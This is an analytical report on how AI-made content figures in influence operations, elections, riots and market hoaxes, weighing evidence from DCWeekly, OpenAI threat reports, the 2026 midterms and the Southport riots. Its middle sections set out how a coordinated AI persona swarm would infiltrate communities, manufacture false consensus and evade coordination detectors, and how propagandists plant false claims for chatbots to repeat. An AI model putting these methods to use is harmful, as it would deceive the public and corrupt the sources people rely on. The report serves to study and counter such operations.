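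Reddit users did not seem to mind machine writing. The researchers compared the votes for machine-written and human comments in 102 cases, each covering one community in one month. They found a consistent difference in only 26, and the machine-written comments did better in 25 of those. But a machine-written comment may be accurate, so these votes don't measure misinformation.

Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, tried to study AI-generated images and misinformation together by following images as people reposted them in five Reddit communities. Images that their programs flagged as both AI-generated and misleading appeared in chains that averaged 27 posts, compared with about 5 for AI images without misinformation and under 3 for misinformation without AI.

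This evidence is weaker than it looks. The program's misinformation labels matched those of human reviewers on only 79.5 per cent of post titles. If Reddit has no record of where a post came from, the method also links it to the previous post with the same image, so two strangers who posted the same picture a year apart can count as one chain. The scores of individual posts suggest the opposite pattern. Misinformation without AI averaged about 35,600, compared with 23,000 for AI misinformation and 1,800 for AI images without misinformation.

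### What a propaganda site gained from AI

The clearest evidence of what AI does for a working influence operation comes from DCWeekly, a website in a Russian operation that posed as an American news outlet with made-up journalists. Until September 2023, it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and the Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. On 20 September, it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media instead.

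Careless editing revealed that the operators were using AI. They published some articles with the model's notes still attached, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light. Other notes contained scores out of 100 for a news story's importance, so the operators apparently also used AI to choose what to publish.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared 22,889 articles from before and after the site switched to AI. The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that drop as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the gain. But they had no similar site without AI for comparison, and they can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

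The mix of subjects also changed, with more articles on guns, crime and international news. The increase in articles on guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. They measured variety with *entropy*, which is zero for a text about a single topic and rises as the text divides more evenly among several. The average entropy per article rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Strictly, this shows that individual articles mixed more topics, not that the whole site covered more of them. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site's coverage had broadened.

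To test persuasiveness, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also found the website equally credible in both periods, although AI had more than doubled its output.

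It is less clear how much this helped the operation. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make DCWeekly look like a real newspaper. The site existed to give more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, a source that looked respectable. Members of the US Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated one of these stories, the claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues measured what the site published and how a sample of readers reacted, but not how many people visited it.

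The low cost of producing articles probably also helped the operators recover after they were exposed. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed the operation in December 2023, and within months similar sites were posing as news outlets in other American cities.

### Two operations from 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes more recent cases. OpenAI rates the impact of the influence operations it finds on a scale from 1 to 6. Few earlier operations had scored above 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), but this time the company gave a Russian operation a 5 and an Iranian one a 4.

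The Russian group worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. It ran a research centre supposedly led by Mia Clark, an AI persona. The centre's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The group also spread fake audio. In one recording, from the time of anti-government protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

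The incident with the widest reach seems to have needed little AI. The operatives said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish outlet reported on one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that AI-made fakes were a minority of the group's work. The group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to its superiors, in which it sometimes took credit for events it had not caused.

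The Iranian operation, with its seven invented journalists, published its articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one of the outlets that ran them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. That figure doesn't show how many people read the articles, which often drew few comments or reactions. Some placements took little skill. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts in advance. The Middle East Monitor, by contrast, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers.

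The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI found that placing stories in established outlets reached more people than running fake accounts did.

These impact ratings need some caution because they come from the company whose product the operators were using and cover only the operations it caught. They also depend partly on fact-checks and official denials, which show that somebody in authority noticed a claim but not that the public believed it.

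Some evidence from outside OpenAI supports the view that much AI-era propaganda has a small audience. Schroeder and colleagues note that few people visit the "Pravda" network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. The Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 also had a narrow audience.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that politicians and parties are now major sources of disinformation in their own countries, so foreign governments are not the main suspects everywhere. Domestic politicians and parties already have the audience that the Russian and Iranian operators were trying to reach.

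### The argument about AI swarms

An *AI swarm* is a group of AI-run accounts that coordinate while posing as independent people. Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms could solve the audience problem by joining communities instead of broadcasting to them. For example, an operator who wants to stop a wind farm that most people in a county support could have the accounts join local online groups.

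The operator starts by creating 50 accounts with *persistent identities*. Each has a name, a history and a memory of what it has said and to whom, so it stays in character from one month to the next. One might post about fishing and another about school meals, and neither mentions wind power for months.

The accounts then infiltrate local groups. Software can map who talks to whom in the county, find the groups most open to the message, and learn each group's slang and worries. The fishing account complains to anglers about noise on the lake, and the school account talks to parents about property taxes.

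Each account then tries slightly different versions of its complaint and records which ones get replies and likes. The swarm shares the successful versions among its accounts and drops the rest, much as an advertiser tests slogans, but faster and with little human supervision.

The last step is *false consensus*. Suppose 100 real residents comment on the plan, 60 in favour and 40 against. If the 50 fake accounts all oppose it, readers see 60 comments in favour and 90 against, and apparent support falls from 60 to 40 per cent. Some residents will change their minds because their neighbours seem to have, and some supporters may stop speaking up. Agreement among many people is good evidence only if they reached their views independently, and here one operator's view is counted 50 times.

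Researchers have shown that parts of this are possible. Language models change opinions in one-to-one conversations, and DCWeekly kept its credibility after it switched to AI. Some operators also appear to be automating fake accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms. The same users invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

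Schroeder and colleagues present the rest as a forecast. They say the harms may appear where platforms reward coordinated messages and do little to check who is behind them. They also mention trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on established news outlets. The persuasion experiments did not test fake crowds.

Infiltration is the most doubtful step. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign of 2016 was held back by slow, expensive human labour, a limit AI would remove. But its posts mostly reached strong Republicans, and hiring more writers would not obviously have changed that. A swarm would do better only if real communities accepted its accounts as members. The Iranian operation did not gain that acceptance with its comments, though it was much cruder than what Schroeder and colleagues describe.

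The known cases can't settle the question, because investigators are more likely to find clumsy operations than good ones. Most of the operations OpenAI has exposed had little impact, but a successful AI swarm might never be exposed.

### How to detect coordination

Older detection methods look for accounts that behave too much alike. Suppose an account has a 1 per cent chance of sharing any given link within an hour of publication. The chance that two independent accounts both do so is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that they both do so for three unrelated links is 1 in a trillion. A platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so on average fewer than one pair would match on all three links by chance. If 50 accounts all share the same three links that quickly, somebody is almost certainly coordinating them.

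A swarm can avoid this test by varying its wording and timing. But its accounts still share a goal, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest looking for groups of accounts whose opinions drift in the same direction. If 50 accounts with nothing else in common all turn against a wind farm in the same two weeks, that is suspicious even if no two use the same words.

Genuine movements can look the same. People who read the same alarming news story will also turn against a wind farm in the same fortnight, which violates the calculation's assumption that they act independently. A strict detector would therefore silence some real protesters. To find out how often this happens, Schroeder and colleagues propose releasing simulated swarms into artificial social networks, where researchers know which accounts are fake.

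Platforms could also ask for stronger proof that an account belongs to a person. This would make a swarm more expensive to run, but criminals can hijack verified accounts, millions of people have no identity documents, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Platforms also don't always want to find fake accounts, because fake activity raises the engagement figures that bring in advertising. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want outside audits and more access for independent researchers. They don't expect any method to catch every swarm, but aim to make running one costly and risky.

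### Planting false claims for chatbots to repeat

Propagandists can also try to spread false claims through chatbots that people already use. In a method sometimes called *LLM grooming*, they fill the web with pages that repeat a false claim. A developer may then train its next model on those pages, or a chatbot that searches the web may cite one the day it is published.

Schroeder and colleagues believe the Pravda network is already doing this. It duplicates its articles across hundreds of web addresses, on sites that are awkward to read and have few visitors, which makes little sense if the intended readers are people. This is reasonable evidence of the operators' intent, but it doesn't show that any chatbot has changed its answers as a result.

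It may not work well, since popular chatbots mostly rejected the false claims in tests by NPR and NewsGuard and by the Brennan Center. But Ahmed notes that some answers in the Brennan Center's test cited erroneous sources, so an answer that is right overall can still cite a bad page.

Neither test was designed to measure planting. Both used well-known falsehoods, so chatbots could draw on many pages from reliable sources that had already discussed them. Planting should work best on subjects that hardly anyone has written about, such as an obscure official or a very recent event. A direct test would be to publish a harmless invented claim on many new websites and ask chatbots about it before and after.

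## Has AI-made content changed the result of an election?

Nobody has shown that AI-made content changed who won a national election. But hardly anyone has been able to measure its effect, and most of the evidence is lists of known fakes and the results of the elections they appeared in.

### The elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum named misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying them. Sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections (Tuquero, 2024, *'Not the AI election'*).

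Few of the fakes that people feared appeared. VICE (2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections. The Institute counted 16 viral cases during the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Union elections combined.

Kapoor and Narayanan's review for the Knight First Amendment Institute examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's worldwide database of political uses of AI, and sorted them by whether the maker meant to deceive. An invented recording of a candidate counted as deceptive, but a parody, an openly translated speech or a chatbot's mistake did not. By this test, 39 cases were not deceptive. In one of them, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read typed messages aloud to voters. Four of the other 39 cases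 were financial scams that used politicians' faces.

Seventy-eight cases is few for a year of elections worldwide, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have missed many. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had 133. Other counts also suggest that AI fakes were a small share of election misinformation. The News Literacy Project, an American charity, found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or staging, as AI-generated ones. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to 1. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Like the figures from Community Notes, these counts miss AI content that nobody recognised as AI-made.

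An honest use of AI can also win votes. Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, campaigned for the Indonesian presidency with a likeable AI-generated cartoon of himself. Golkar, a party that backed him, posted a video in which an AI version of the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates (NPR, 2024). Prabowo won, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a cartoon avatar would have cost a campaign very little without AI. That is a good reason to doubt that AI changed the result, though the cartoon itself may still have helped him.

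The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire were the clearest American attempt to use AI to keep people from voting. The Federal Communications Commission fined the person responsible $6 million, and nobody repeated them on that scale. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University researcher who helps run a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero that bans, detection and public warnings had all mattered. OpenAI and Meta said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. If Schiff is right that such safeguards mattered, 2024 is a poor guide to later elections, because AI tools readily made convincing election fakes in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests.

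### Slovakia, Ireland and the Netherlands

Slovakia's election in September 2023 is the most commonly cited example of one that a deepfake may have decided. Two days before the vote, during a legal ban on campaigning, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the election. The last polls had suggested a close race, and Šimečka's party lost by about five points to the party of Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine.

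A poll of 1,000 people that put both parties at 20 per cent would have a margin of error of about 4 points on the gap between them. Sampling error alone could therefore explain most of a five-point surprise, even before allowing for people who changed their minds for other reasons. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) that Slovak voters were already unusually receptive to pro-Russian disinformation, much of which their own politicians spread. The recording was dangerous because it came out when Šimečka had little chance to answer it, but nobody has separated its effect from that of everything else that happened that week.

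A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the favourite, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 per cent, so any damage was smaller than her lead. The same month, two Dutch members of parliament from Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom turned out to be running a Facebook page that posted AI images of Frans Timmermans, leader of the main left-wing alliance. Wilders apologised, and both his party and Timmermans's alliance lost seats. Both sets of fakes are well documented, but there is no good estimate of how many votes either changed.

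### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising, began counting these advertisements in the spring. In late May it reported at least $19.7 million of spending on them in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). By early September it had found 164 of them, with spending of just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By mid-October the count had risen to 220 and spending to at least $137 million, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put total spending at $187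 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total.

The project's estimate for 2024 was only $50,000, according to Shuham (2026) in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, so almost any serious use of AI would have produced an enormous ratio. The new total is modest as a share of all political advertising. Advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks from 28 September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). AI advertisements for the whole election cycle cost about 40 per cent of that.

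The project's $187 million figure counts the full estimated spending on any advertisement that AI "generated or enhanced", even if AI made only part of it, so it doesn't measure how much AI added. In September, spending averaged nearly $490,000 per advertisement. AI video is cheap to generate, so almost all of that money must have gone on airtime and online promotion, which campaigns also have to buy for ordinary advertisements.

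Republican candidates and their allies sponsored most of the advertisements. In the September count, they accounted for 80 per cent of the advertisements and 83 per cent of the spending, compared with 11 and 14 per cent for the Democratic side. By the end, the Republican share of the advertisements was 90 per cent. The Democrats' restraint was partly deliberate. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Democratic operatives as worried about privacy and their own jobs, and Shuham describes a training course that advised progressive campaigns against making fake videos of opponents. But candidates from both parties had used AI in the Texas primaries.

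In September, 69 per cent of the AI advertisements, accounting for 78 per cent of the spending, carried no disclaimer about AI. No federal law requires one, and Ridout and Franz (2026), two of the project's directors, describe the state laws as a patchwork in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*.

### The deepfakes of James Talarico

The most prominent case was that of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. He had already appeared in the Republican deepfake that showed him reading his old posts aloud when a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, released six more AI advertisements in June. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one in which Talarico wears a dress and sings about changing the gender of "all your offspring" to the tune of "My Favorite Things", and another in which he rolls out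 a welcome mat at the border while armed men cheer.

Few viewers can have mistaken the song for a real performance, but it could still have misled them about Talarico's policies, since he says he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. Talarico had said the border should have a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door", but the border advertisement left out the lock. His opponent, Ken Paxton, later released a more realistic advertisement in which an AI-generated Talarico delivered some of his most controversial statements, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026).

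The Citizens for Sanity advertisements appeared about 1.4 million times on Facebook. They may have reached 1.4 million people, or far fewer if people saw them several times. A Texas law makes it a crime to publish political deepfakes within 30 days of an election, so it did not cover advertisements released in June.

Talarico responded by making the fakes an issue. One of his advertisements showed him walking past television sets playing the attacks, and another carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". In a poll of 1,568 likely voters, around nine in ten called it completely unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. That gave some reason to expect a backlash, though disapproval in a poll doesn't necessarily change votes. Scott Brennen, a researcher who tested AI labels on political advertisements, told Marketplace (2024) that the labels hurt the candidate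 who had used AI only slightly. Many people never noticed the label, and people rated candidates lower if they were from their own party or no party, but not necessarily if they were from the opposing party.

Talarico won by 12 points. After Republicans lost up and down the ballot, Javaid (2026) concluded that *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) took a similar view of the result, though its experts thought AI might have deepened divisions and eroded trust.

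### Why a defeat does not measure an effect

AI-made content almost certainly did not change who won in Texas. The AI attacks were meant to help Paxton, and he lost. A backlash against them would have had to move the margin by more than 12 points to have given Talarico the seat, which means more than 6 in every 100 voters switching sides. No study of political advertising gives reason to expect an effect that large.

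The attacks may still have had an effect. Talarico won by 12 points, but they could have reduced his margin from 14 points, or backfired and raised it from 11. The result can't show which happened, because there is no Texas election without AI advertisements to compare it with.

The effect of AI-made content also can't be inferred from the margin, because too many other things influenced the race. *How Talarico beat Musk's millions in Texas* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the two sides spent a combined $560 million, including at least $224 million from Elon Musk in support of Paxton. When Talarico missed nearly two weeks of public events with the flu, Paxton's campaign fuelled a rumour that he was in a mental hospital in Ohio. The rumour spread without a deepfake and collapsed within hours once the hospital denied it.

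Comparing many races wouldn't solve the problem. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) notes that Republicans ran most of the AI advertisements in a year when the public was worried about the cost of living and the Republican president's approval was low. Candidates backed by more AI advertising would therefore have done worse on average even if the advertisements had no effect. Parties and donors also spend most where they fear losing, which would make the advertisements look harmful to the side that paid for them. Comparing Republicans only with other Republicans would remove the distortion caused by party but not the one caused by spending.

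An effect large enough to matter could easily go unnoticed. If a race was decided by half a percentage point, a quarter of a point of voters switching sides would have tied it. No opinion poll is precise enough to detect a change that small, and nobody would think to look for it if the result was close to what people expected. The conclusion that AI didn't change the result is best supported in races where the side that used AI more lost, and least supported where that side narrowly won.

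Without AI, Citizens for Sanity could have spent its money on advertisements with an actor, a cartoon or real clips taken out of context, so its AI advertisements are also best compared with those. In the Utah Valley University experiment, deepfakes and real videos changed votes by similar amounts. If that holds for attack advertisements, the AI versions probably had about the same effect as ordinary ones would have, and the effect of AI itself on the Texas result was close to zero. AI might still have allowed some attacks that no one would otherwise have staged, and the experiment can't show how well those work.

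### What the advertising counts leave out

The Wesleyan researchers found advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and staff who spotted AI images, and they say their total is an undercount. This method is best at finding lurid deepfakes and would miss a script that a language model wrote for a human actor, so it could overstate the gap between the parties. Democratic firms were using AI to draft fundraising emails as soon as news broke, according to Shuham.

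Private messages are harder to count because fact-checkers and advertising trackers can't see them. A trader in Jaipur, India, told NPR in 2024 that friends had forwarded him AI-made memes. Phone calls would also go unrecorded, and in April 2026 a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would soon call voters to persuade them. One-to-one conversation is the form of AI persuasion with the largest measured effects, but counts of advertisements would not include it.

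Some campaigns are also trying to influence what chatbots tell voters. About 200 campaigns, from federal races to school boards, used CampSight, a progressive group's tool, to monitor chatbots' answers about candidates. The tool also gives campaigns ways to improve those answers, such as publishing full written policies. This is legitimate and may even lead to better answers, but no count of AI content would include it.

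Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. Bode and Groome describe tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton University in which chatbots answered questions about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible. Accuracy was mostly between 92 and 95 per cent, but lower in Spanish. At those rates, if a tenth of the roughly 21 million American adults who used chatbots for election information each asked one such question, between about 105,000 and 168,000 people would have received a wrong answer. How many of them then failed to vote is unknown, and many of the errors may have been too minor to stop anyone.

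### A test that could find an effect

A campaign could measure the effect of its own AI advertisements by holding them back from some voters at random. Vote choice is secret, so researchers would need either to survey people afterwards or to use published results for small areas. Surveys have to be huge. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two equal groups in a race split about evenly, the number of voters needed in each group is roughly:

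2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 is for the usual 5 per cent significance test, the 0.84 is for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and the 0.25 is the variance of a vote split 50–50. Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point (*d* = 0.01) requires about 39,000 people in each group, and detecting half a point requires about 157,000.

Using published election results avoids the cost of all those interviews. Suppose a campaign picks 2,000 precincts, the small areas in which American officials count votes, and randomly assigns them to two equal groups. It shows the AI advertisement online in only one group. Past results predict much of how each precinct votes. If the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 3 points, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.4 points. If only a third of voters in the targeted precincts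 saw the advertisement, it would need to have an effect of 1.2 points among those who did to produce that average. Advertising usually has a smaller effect, so a good trial would need several thousand more precincts or an advertisement that reached more people.

A third group should see the same message made without AI, either performed by an actor or written as text, to show what AI adds. Even this trial, like the experiments in which people left Facebook, would miss effects that reach every group, such as the effects of news coverage about the advertisement.

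Researchers could not ethically spread a deceptive deepfake to real voters, but they could study one that somebody else had released if they knew who had received it. Whether an American voted is generally public record, though their choice of candidate is not. With a list of the numbers that received the fake Biden call, researchers could check whether those people voted less often than similar people who were not called. The comparison would be most convincing if the caller had picked numbers from a longer list more or less at random. When a fake spreads through a social media feed, only the platform has a list of who received it.

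## Can fake content set off violence, panic or financial losses?

To change most election results, a false story about a candidate has to sway thousands of voters and still be believed on polling day. In a crisis, a false belief may need to last only a few hours, and a few hundred people are enough for a riot. Someone who throws a brick at a mosque can't undo it after learning the truth the next day. So it is little comfort that most of the opinion change in the persuasion experiments faded within months.

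Corrections also come slowly. Anyone can repost a claim in seconds, but an official has to find out what happened before denying it, and the law may restrict what the official can say.

### Two pictures of damage

On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of smoke rising near the Pentagon appeared on Facebook. It soon reached Twitter accounts with millions of followers, including those of RT and the financial site ZeroHedge, according to The Standard's *Bogus photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks*. Just after 10 a.m. the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by about 0.3 per cent (Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023)). The dip lasted ten minutes, according to The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023). The fact-checking site Snopes says only that the picture "may have" moved the market and may have been AI-generated.

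A drop of that size is common. If the index's daily moves have a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and volatility is even across the trading day, its ten-minute moves have a standard deviation of about 0.16 per cent. A fall of 0.3 per cent or more would then happen by chance in about 3 per cent of ten-minute periods, or roughly once a day. The picture was still probably the cause, because the index fell in the same minutes that the picture was spreading and recovered as news of the hoax got out. However, prices tend to move more soon after the market opens, which makes a coincidence somewhat more likely.

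A false report in plain text has had a larger effect. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that there had been explosions at the White House. The post had no picture, but the news agency's name evidently made it credible enough to move the market. The S&P 500 fell by nearly 1 per cent and recovered within minutes.

Cause and effect are clearer in a case from Lancaster, in north-west England. After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in December 2025, a picture spread that seemed to show a railway bridge there badly damaged. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while it inspected the bridge, which was undamaged, and 32 services were delayed (1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025)). Two weeks later, the picture's origin was still unverified and the use of AI was only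 suspected, according to CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025).

Network Rail had reason to stop trains even if its staff thought the picture was almost certainly wrong. To use invented figures, suppose that, given the picture, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bridge had failed, and that a train running onto a broken bridge would cost £200 million in deaths and damage. Carrying on would then have an expected cost of £200,000, so a short stoppage would make sense. Any organisation responsible for safety has to reason in roughly this way, which makes it easy to disrupt.

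A phone call describing the same damage might also have stopped the trains. Lord Hendy, the rail minister, told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unsolicited and unconfirmed report (Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025)). Still, a picture probably makes such a report harder to dismiss, especially just after a real earthquake.

In *How AI hoaxes could move markets*, Oxley sees the bridge case as a warning about brief financial hoaxes. Based on the Pentagon figures, someone who bet $10 million on a fall in the index and timed it perfectly would have made only about $30,000. A hoax about a single company could move its share price much further.

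### A false name and the riots of 2024

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, north-west England. Riots followed in England and Northern Ireland for more than a week. The targets included mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers (Hyphen, *Extend Southport inquiry to cover riots, say Muslim leaders*, 2026). More than 300 police officers were injured (Eastern Eye, *Watchdog slams police for handling of anti immigration riots*). Police made over 1,500 arrests (Jacques, *Quick fixes not enough to address policing lessons of summer 2024 disorder*, 2025).

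The BBC's *How a deleted LinkedIn post was weaponised and seen by millions* reconstructs how the rumours began. The table also includes the time of a website's post, taken from The Independent's *How lies and disinformation about Southport knife attack suspect led to riots*, and the time of the police denial, taken from the Oman Observer.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, just before noon | The attack |
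| About three hours later | A local man writes on LinkedIn that a "migrant" did it |
| 16:49 | An X user posts a false name, "Ali-Al-Shakati", with a screenshot of the LinkedIn post |
| 17:25 | Police say they have arrested a 17-year-old from a nearby village, and later add that he was born in Cardiff |
| 17:51 | The website Channel3Now posts the false name |
| About 18:00 | Someone sets up a Telegram group, Southport Wake Up, which goes on to advertise a protest |
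| 30 July, midday | Police say the name is wrong |
| 30 July, 20:00 | Advertised start of the protest, which turns into the first riot |

The rumour began with ordinary text posts. The local man told the BBC that he had only posted what he had heard. The X user said she had copied the name from another post, since deleted. Police arrested her and released her without charge.

By 3 p.m. on the day of the first riot, more than 18,000 X accounts had mentioned the name over 30,000 times, according to evidence that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism, gave to Parliament (ISD (2025)). X's software recommended the name to users, and its search page was still suggesting it almost nine hours after the police denial. The Oman Observer's figure of about 27 million views within a day for a single post with the name probably covers many posts, since the BBC counted just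 over 3 million views on X for the screenshot that accompanied the name.

One way AI came into the riots was through Channel3Now, a site that appears to have been largely automated. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found that its owners had set it up through a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of passive income, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*. The site mixed the false name with genuine police statements, and its post on X drew nearly 2 million views. It made the rumour look like news but didn't start it, because the name had appeared on X an hour before the site published it.

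People also made AI images and songs. One image showed a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) describes songs that called on listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer. *How fake AI images sparked the Southport riots* (2025), a short explanatory video from LSE, claims that such images started the violence. The BBC's timeline doesn't support that, because it includes no AI images. The images described here were also caricatures. They may have encouraged people who were already angry, but they gave nobody a new reason to blame Muslims for the killings. The false name seemed to give people that reason, and it almost certainly did more to start the violence than any AI image.

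It is less certain how much the name contributed to the violence. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) concludes that online activity played a key part in driving the riots, but some of its witnesses warned against blaming social media alone. Many people believed the killer was a migrant before they heard a name. Police had announced his birthplace about a day before the first riot, and the riots continued for days after police denied the name, so correcting the facts sooner might not have stopped everyone. Studies of hate crime in Germany and Russia likewise found that social media did the most harm where hostility was already strong. Rioters also needed to know when and where to gather, and the Telegram group gave them accurate details.

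### Wars and terrorist attacks

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute identified at least 15 crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI-related threats played a part, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. AI content now often turns up in emergencies, but the count isn't evidence that it made them worse, because the researchers were looking for crises where it had appeared.

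After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, a deepfake that appeared to show a survivor faking his injuries drew more than 10 million views. Stockwell says it fed antisemitic conspiracy theories that Israel had staged the attack. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in 2025, both sides circulated AI videos of missile strikes on cities. Stockwell plausibly suggests that these may have confused civilians looking for safety, but cites no case of anyone going the wrong way because of one.

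The audiences seem to have grown since. In March 2026, AI-made battle videos and suspected fake satellite images of a new war appeared to have drawn hundreds of millions of views, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*. But view counts are weak evidence that the fakes caused panic, because people under bombardment are frightened anyway and viewers abroad can do little about what they see.

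Old footage can also mislead people in much the same way as AI-generated content. ISD found 34 false or misleading images and videos that users posted within seven hours of Iran's drone launch against Israel in April 2024. They drew over 37 million views on X in the next day, and included both AI-generated material and real pictures from earlier conflicts.

### Rumours and bank runs

A short-lived false belief could do the most financial damage by starting a bank run, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Banks have worried more about online rumours since March 2023, when customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours (Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025)). But those customers had good reason to worry, because the bank had just announced a large loss and most of its deposits were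 above the government insurance limit.

Two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, polled 500 people in the UK on AI-generated false stories about banks. After seeing the material, 33.6 per cent said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2 per cent somewhat likely, according to Tech Monitor. The firms projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw an average balance of £8,267 each, or £3.3 million in total. They put the cost at as little as £10 for every £1 million withdrawn.

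The main problem with the projection is the assumption that two-thirds of the people who said they were likely to move their money would do it, and that each would take out everything. The poll's sample size matters less, since the margin of error is only about 4 points. Moving your money is harder than telling a pollster you would, because you have to open another account and may lose interest on your savings. British deposit insurance also covers far more than £8,267, so most customers would gain nothing by moving their money.

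Everyone in the poll was shown the content, but people who receive an advertisement may not read it. Suppose 5 per cent of recipients read it, the same share of those readers as in the poll say they would move their money, and a tenth of those people follow through. Then 1,000 advertisements would produce about 3 withdrawals, worth £25,000. The 5 per cent and the tenth are guesses, but so is the firms' assumption about how many people would act, and the estimate changes more than a hundredfold depending on which guesses are used.

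The estimate also leaves out that people who see a queue may join it, which could make the run worse. If each withdrawal leads to *r* more on average, and *r* is below 1, then *n* initial withdrawals grow to *n* ÷ (1 − *r*) in total. With 100 initial withdrawals, the total is 200 if *r* is 0.5 and 1,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* reaches 1, the run keeps growing until the bank closes or no customers are left to withdraw. A rumour is therefore most dangerous to a bank whose customers are already nervous and so more likely to join a queue.

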